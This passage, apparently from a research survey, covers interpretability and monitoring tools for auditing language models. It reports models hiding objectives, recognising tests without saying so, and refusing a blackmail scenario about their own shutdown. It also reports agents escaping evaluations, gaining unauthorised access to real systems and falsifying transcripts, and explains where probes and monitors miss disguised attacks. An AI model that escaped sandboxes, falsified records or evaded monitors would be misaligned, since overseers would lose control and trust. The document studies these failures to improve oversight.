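If h has length 10 and v is (3, 4), which has length 5, v is doubled to (6, 8) before it is added. The oracle is trained on about a million examples, including questions about a model's instructions, yes-or-no questions about texts, and exercises in predicting nearby words. None come from models with planted secrets.

Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracles on models meant to conceal information. Some gave hints about a word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier white-box method. On models that followed a hidden coded instruction, the oracle scored 59% and the best earlier method scored 52%. Other models assumed the user's gender, like the model Kempf and colleagues studied. On these, an oracle trained on a single type of question scored 91% with its best training setting and 65% with the next best.

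In these tests, the researchers already knew what to ask. They wrote two questions for each kind of secret and used whichever worked better on separate validation prompts. An auditor with no reason to suspect a gender assumption might never ask about it. In a more open test on models trained to give bad advice, the oracle received only activation differences and a general request for a description. An agent using the oracle's answers averaged 2 out of 5, enough to identify the subject of the training. It scored about the same with the method of Minder and colleagues. On three of the four tasks, the oracles matched or beat every other method, including black-box ones. They often guessed wrong without indicating doubt.

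*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that an oracle can reconstruct the surrounding words from the activations and answer from those words, so a correct answer doesn't always mean that it has found something beyond the text. The secret-word test avoids this problem because the word does not appear in the text.

Natural language autoencoders don't need a question at all. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. Training reduces the squared distance between the original activation and the rebuilt one:

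loss = ‖h − rebuild(describe(h))‖²

The researchers gave this tool to an agent auditing the model from the reward-model game. Without access to the training data, the agent found the hidden objective in 12 to 15% of audits, according to Anthropic's summary of the work, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026). Without the tool, it succeeded in less than 3%, even with other interpretability tools. The human reward-model game did not include this test of internals without training data.

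It is less clear that the tool works by reading the activations. Both copies start from the faulty model, which already contains knowledge of the reward-model flaws. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think the training may bring out this knowledge, in which case the descriptions are partly a new way to elicit it. The grading also somewhat favoured the new evidence, because the researchers had revised the rules to credit finding the objective through the model's internals.

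The tool helped agents explain the odd behaviours they had seen, but didn't significantly increase the number of behaviours they found. When agents could search the early training data, which contained the invented documents, they usually found the answer almost at once and gained nothing from the tool. The tool's descriptions can include invented details, so the researchers look for themes that recur over several words.

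More training doesn't reliably fix such problems. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, built tests with known answers, such as whether a model had been misled by a hint or had made something up without saying so. Results on every test improved early in training, but longer training could make some worse. Using activations from several layers and positions, along with changes that reduced false claims, improved the results.

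### Whether the features or the agents fall short

In the reward-model game, agents could succeed with an SAE trained on the invented documents, but not with one trained only on general text. The general SAE had features for individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but none for the idea of reward-model flaws that connected them, so even a better agent could not have found such a feature.

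In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much information a tool provides separately from the agent's skill. They trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions from ten facts, using rules that depended on one to four of them. For example, a model might approve a forbidden request only if oversight is low, logging is off and estimated risk is above 70. They also trained some models to explain their real rule, some to give a false explanation based on other facts, and some to give no explanation.

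An agent saw ten of a model's decisions, received the output of one tool on those same cases, and predicted the model's decisions on 90 others. GPT-5.1 worked out the rule behind the decisions, to reduce the risk that a weak agent would miss useful evidence. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions.

| Extra information | No explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
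| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| SAE features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |
| Search through possible rules, no tool or agent | 77.1 | 76.3 | 78.5 |

Relevance patching uses the network's internal calculations to estimate how much each fact contributed to a decision. It was the best white-box method, while SAE features and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit. The last row shows the results of a simple program that was given the general form of the rules and took a vote among the rules that fit the ten decisions. The program had no access to the model's internals, but it did nearly as well as relevance patching when the model's explanations were false.

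Zhong and colleagues then left the agent out and tested whether each tool's scores could separate the facts in a rule from the others. Relevance patching and a simpler gradient method had AUROCs above 0.79, while SAE features scored about 0.50, no better than guessing. The agent therefore didn't cause the poor SAE results in this experiment. The features mainly reflected which facts were in the text, and their scores were almost useless for identifying which ones the model used.

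The information was still in the network, since the gradient methods extracted it. The SAEs came from the original Gemma model, and the researchers matched features to facts through automatic labels, so they would have missed a useful feature with a misleading label. These are limits of current dictionaries and labels, and some internal feature might still predict the decisions. An automated research agent spent about 25 hours trying to improve the method but gained only one or two points over relevance patching, and its attempts to use SAE features did not help.

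The advantage of relevance patching might disappear in an ordinary audit. The agents in this experiment couldn't choose which cases to see. An auditor who could change one fact at a time and see whether the decision changed could learn much of the same information from the model's answers. When agents had seen only three decisions, relevance patching improved their predictions by about ten points where the model gave no explanation or a false one, but this advantage shrank as they saw more decisions.

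## Internal measurements on released models

A model about to be released has no planted fault that its developer can check an audit against, and after release the developer learns only about the failures that somebody notices. Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI still now use activations to monitor their models, and Anthropic also examines activations before release.

### Attacks buried in long prompts

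Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes to flag requests to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks. Their findings shaped the probes that Google now runs in its public Gemini products.

The researchers trained most of the probes without long prompts, which require much more computation to train on. But Gemini accepts about a million tokens, enough for several code repositories, and an attacker can hide a harmful request in a prompt that long. To simulate this, they added harmful and harmless requests to large amounts of public code. They also tested the probes on conversations that become malicious over several turns, which the training data did include, and on attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as part of a story.

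The table gives error rates in percent. The last two rows are language models that read the prompt and judge it, without using activations.

| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Multi-turn attacks missed | Rewritten attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 13.7 | 99.1 | 0.5 | 63.3 | 47.6 |
| Attention probe | 10.0 | 87.9 | 0.0 | 35.9 | 43.4 |
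| Attention probe, highest scores only | 8.4 | 0.0 | 44.0 | 2.7 | 3.9 |
| Selected probe, ten-token windows | 8.6 | 3.0 | 1.2 | 26.3 | 42.5 |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 9.4 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 29.3 | 35.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6 | 6.1 | 0.7 | 13.5 | 20.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 11.4 | 55.4 | 0.2 | 27.4 | 41.8 |

The linear probe failed on long prompts because it gives every token a score and averages them. Suppose 100 tokens of an attack score 5 each and 20 surrounding tokens score −1. The average is (500 − 20)/120 = 4, which clearly indicates an attack. If the same 100 tokens sit among 900,000 tokens of code that score −1, the average is almost −1, which is what harmless code would score. An attention probe learns to give some tokens more weight, but the small weights on hundreds of thousands of other tokens can still add up and outweigh those on the attack.

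Using only the highest scores solves that problem and creates another. If each of 900,000 harmless tokens had an independent one-in-a-million chance of scoring above the threshold, the chance that at least one would do so is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^900,000 ≈ 0.59

The third row of the table shows this effect. That probe missed no long attacks but flagged 44% of long harmless prompts. The selected probe instead takes a weighted average over each run of ten neighbouring tokens and uses the highest of these averages. A single odd token is less likely to cause a false alarm, and a harmful passage still scores high. Training an attention probe on long prompts worked about as well, but cost 22 times as much as training on short ones.

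The repair worked for long inputs, but the selected probe still missed 42.5% of the attacks that had been rewritten to disguise them, about twice as many as Gemini 2.5 Flash missed. Kramár and colleagues say that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

A single overall score would have hidden much of this. Kramár and colleagues weighted false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks, because nearly all real requests are harmless. The attention probe that missed 87.9% of long attacks had a weighted error of 3.5%, compared with 2.6% for the selected probe.

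The probe's main advantage over a language model is that it costs less than a ten-thousandth as much. It works best as a first filter that passes uncertain cases to the language model. Sending 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than either method alone, though the margins of error were wide. The probe's flags also need a second check because attacks are rare. If a million long prompts included 100 attacks, the selected probe would catch 97 of them but also flag about 12,300 harmless prompts.

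Kramár and colleagues found the weakness by running the probes on long prompts, so they didn't predict it from internal features. They also chose their probe after comparing the candidates on the test sets, which may make its scores slightly too high. The test sets only resemble live traffic, so they don't measure the product's error rate.

### Monitoring a model's own misbehaviour

Anthropic has developed similar probes for its own products. According to *AI safety at the frontier*, a review of papers from January 2026, they use activations from every layer and cover both the request and the answer, while Google's use one layer and only the request. Anthropic's probes are meant to detect help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and did well against testers who tried to get past them. Both systems are meant to stop harmful users, and neither addresses a model that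 misbehaves by itself or one that learns during training to produce activations the probe doesn't detect.

OpenAI uses activation probes as the first layer of a monitoring system, which it describes in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026). A language model then reviews what the probes flag, and an agent investigates the cases that still seem suspicious.

OpenAI sets the probes to flag generously and accepts false alarms. Diario TI's *OpenAI* reports that the company also sends a random 5% of unflagged traffic to the reviewer, because it is still assessing whether the probes detect unknown kinds of misalignment. This sample gives an estimate of what the probes miss:

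missed cases ≈ cases found in the sample / 0.05

If the reviewer finds three missed cases, there are probably about 60 in all the unflagged traffic. The estimate is poor for rare failures. If the unflagged traffic contained 40 missed cases, the sample would include none of them about 13% of the time. The estimate also counts only misbehaviour that the reviewer can recognise from the text.

The most sensitive traffic skips the probes. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* reports that training runs for the most advanced models, and internal use of OpenAI's coding agent Codex, go straight to the reviewer. In September 2026, a model in training found a way to reach the internet from an isolated environment, and Diario TI reports that the monitors caught it within 15 minutes. If this was one of the training runs that skip the probes, the alert came from reading text rather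 than from the probes.

### Suppressing the recognition of a test

Auditors worry that a model behaves well in pre-release tests only because it recognises them as tests. Anthropic has used internal features to examine this in several system cards, the documents a developer publishes about a new model's abilities and risks.

The first case is Anthropic's 2025 *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*. According to the summary of the audit in *Tim Hua's Shortform*, the model showed more awareness of being tested as training went on, and SAE features related to evaluations became more active. To suppress this awareness, the researchers used SAE features as well as directions obtained by contrasting sentences, such as one that introduced a scenario as fiction and one that introduced it as real. They subtracted these directions from the activations, much as Ball and colleagues had done with jailbreak vectors.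 The model then spoke less often about being tested and sometimes gave more misaligned answers.

The researchers already had behavioural evidence before the suppression experiment, in transcripts where the model said it suspected a test. The suppression added a prediction that the model would behave worse in situations it took to be real. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, calls the result consistent with that hypothesis but says questions about causality remain. For example, the subtraction may disturb something else in the model, such as its general caution.

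The forecast may not have needed SAE features. Nanda (2025) cites this audit in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* as an example of simple steering outperforming more complex methods. OpenAI and Apollo Research, a safety lab, got a similar result by editing only text. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* reports that covert misbehaviour increased when the researchers deleted mentions of being tested from a model's written reasoning, and decreased when they added such mentions.

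Editing text can't help if the model never writes down its suspicion. In the second case, Anthropic used natural language autoencoders, which describe activations in words, to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. One test scenario gave the model a chance to blackmail an engineer who planned to shut it down. The model refused on ethical grounds and wrote nothing about a test, but the descriptions of its activations included "safety evaluation context". The Decoder reports that this measure of unstated test recognition exceeded 5% in ten of 16 evaluations, while stated recognition stayed near zero in most of them.

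In this case, the internal finding came before any failure. The model had behaved well in the test, but the descriptions gave a reason to doubt that it would do so elsewhere. These descriptions can include invented details, and even a correct one doesn't establish that the model would have chosen blackmail if it had thought the situation was real.

In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview (2026), Anthropic measured how often the model recognized that it was being tested without saying so, and also suppressed that recognition. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of that part of the card, reports a recognition rate of about 29% across the audit scenarios. Suppression made the model more willing to assist misuse and follow harmful instructions, but had limited effects on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation. Even with suppression, the model misbehaved less than Claude Opus 4.6 and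 Sonnet 4.6 did without it.

We can make a rough estimate of how much a recognition rate of 29% could distort an audit. Suppose the model misbehaves in 1% of scenarios, and never in those it recognises as tests. If the scenarios are otherwise alike, then

rate without recognition = 1% / (1 − 0.29) ≈ 1.4%

That correction is modest, but it could be far larger if the recognised scenarios are also the most tempting, which seems likely for something as contrived as the blackmail test. For Mythos Preview, too, the researchers first measured unspoken recognition internally, then produced the extra misbehaviour themselves by suppressing that recognition.

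None of the three audits checked the forecast against the model's behavior in ordinary use. OpenAI made this kind of comparison for its own models and found the opposite pattern. *How we measure alignment* reports that models that often reason about how a test works respected warnings more often in production than in comparable tests. OpenAI found this somewhat surprising and suggests that what a model thinks a test is measuring helps explain the gap. Models that scored better in the tests still tended to do better in production. OpenAI's models differ from Anthropic's, but the result is a reason not to assume that a model behaves in ordinary use as it does under suppression.

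### Warnings before the incidents of summer 2026

The closest thing to a confirmed internal warning concerns Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic reported in the model's June 2026 system card that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals. Interpretability analyses indicated that the model represented these actions as transgressive while taking them.

That summer, several Claude models acted this way outside their tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which models gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity evaluations, after an outside company's test environment mistakenly let them reach the internet. In a fourth incident, Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online during a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). Anthropic had switched off the models' cyber safeguards for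 these evaluations. It attributes the incidents partly to security failures and partly to two alignment problems, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. It says earlier system cards had described both alignment problems.

The warning was therefore real, but behavioural tests, not the internal analysis, revealed the recklessness reported in the June card. The internal analysis made the finding more worrying because it was evidence against the idea that the model simply didn't know it was breaking rules. It didn't show where or how often the recklessness would appear.

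In July, AI agents at OpenAI escaped from a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Investigators apparently had no internal measurements to consult. Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, points out that OpenAI's monitoring of written reasoning wasn't running at the time. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research later spent six days at OpenAI investigating. They worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts, and METR found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. The words "activation" and "interpretability" don't appear in METR's 91-page report or OpenAI's 51-page one. METR couldn't run the model itself, and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either.

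OpenAI has since replayed the recorded behaviour through its current monitors. Diario TI reports that the monitors raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the first escape, more than 30 hours before the agents had breached Hugging Face. The replay tested the whole monitoring system on a failure OpenAI already knew about, so it provides little evidence of how the probes would respond to a new one.

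As of early December 2026, no developer has documented an internal measurement that predicted a failure that behavioural tests had not already revealed and that people later saw in use.

### How far developers rely on these tools

Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly at a full account of how models work, and now gives more weight to research that could help with safety within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, but the team doesn't consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

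This limitation is more serious because the alternative, monitoring a model's written reasoning, is getting worse. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. In the Astra system card, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, OpenAI treats monitoring as an additional layer of protection and says that nothing can substitute for the model's own alignment. The three approaches OpenAI describes for measuring alignment are fixed tests, observation of models in training and use, and AI agents that try to provoke misbehaviour. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) says that many monitoring techniques, of all kinds, are new and that how well they work is poorly understood.

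In an October 2026 review of Anthropic's risk report, METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models low. But METR based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". It wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples withheld from the public version also led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. METR would not have needed to rely on the models' limited capabilities if internal measurements could already show that a model had no dangerous hidden tendencies.

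In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from very low to low. It attributes the change to greater uncertainty after the incidents in cybersecurity evaluations, which are behavioural evidence.

### Why a successful warning is hard to count

The lack of a documented case is weaker evidence against internal forecasts than it may seem. A developer who believes a warning will normally retrain the model or block the dangerous inputs. No failure then occurs, whether the warning was correct or false. Even a developer who acted on 20 warnings and saw no failures would not know how many of them were correct.

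Missed failures are easier to see than prevented ones, because after an incident investigators can check whether anything had predicted it. Public records will therefore tend to make internal methods look worse than they are. But a developer who has repaired a model may count every month without an incident as a success, which makes the methods look better than they are. The July incident doesn't count as a miss for internal methods, since nobody seems to have been measuring the model's activations.

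A developer could get a clearer answer by keeping a copy of the model from before the repair. Researchers would write down which inputs each warning concerns, then run the old copy in a secure test environment on those inputs and on similar ones that no warning covers. If the old copy failed on the inputs for 12 of 20 warnings but on only one of 20 comparison sets, the measurement would have predicted some failures, even though no user ever saw them. Kramár and colleagues' probes could be tested similarly on live traffic, by recording their flags without acting on them and having people review a sample of flagged and unflagged requests.

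This works only if the warning specifies which inputs should cause failures. A finding that a model recognises 29% of its tests doesn't identify any request that we should expect the released model to fail on. Testing the finding on the old copy would also be difficult, because that copy might recognise the new test.
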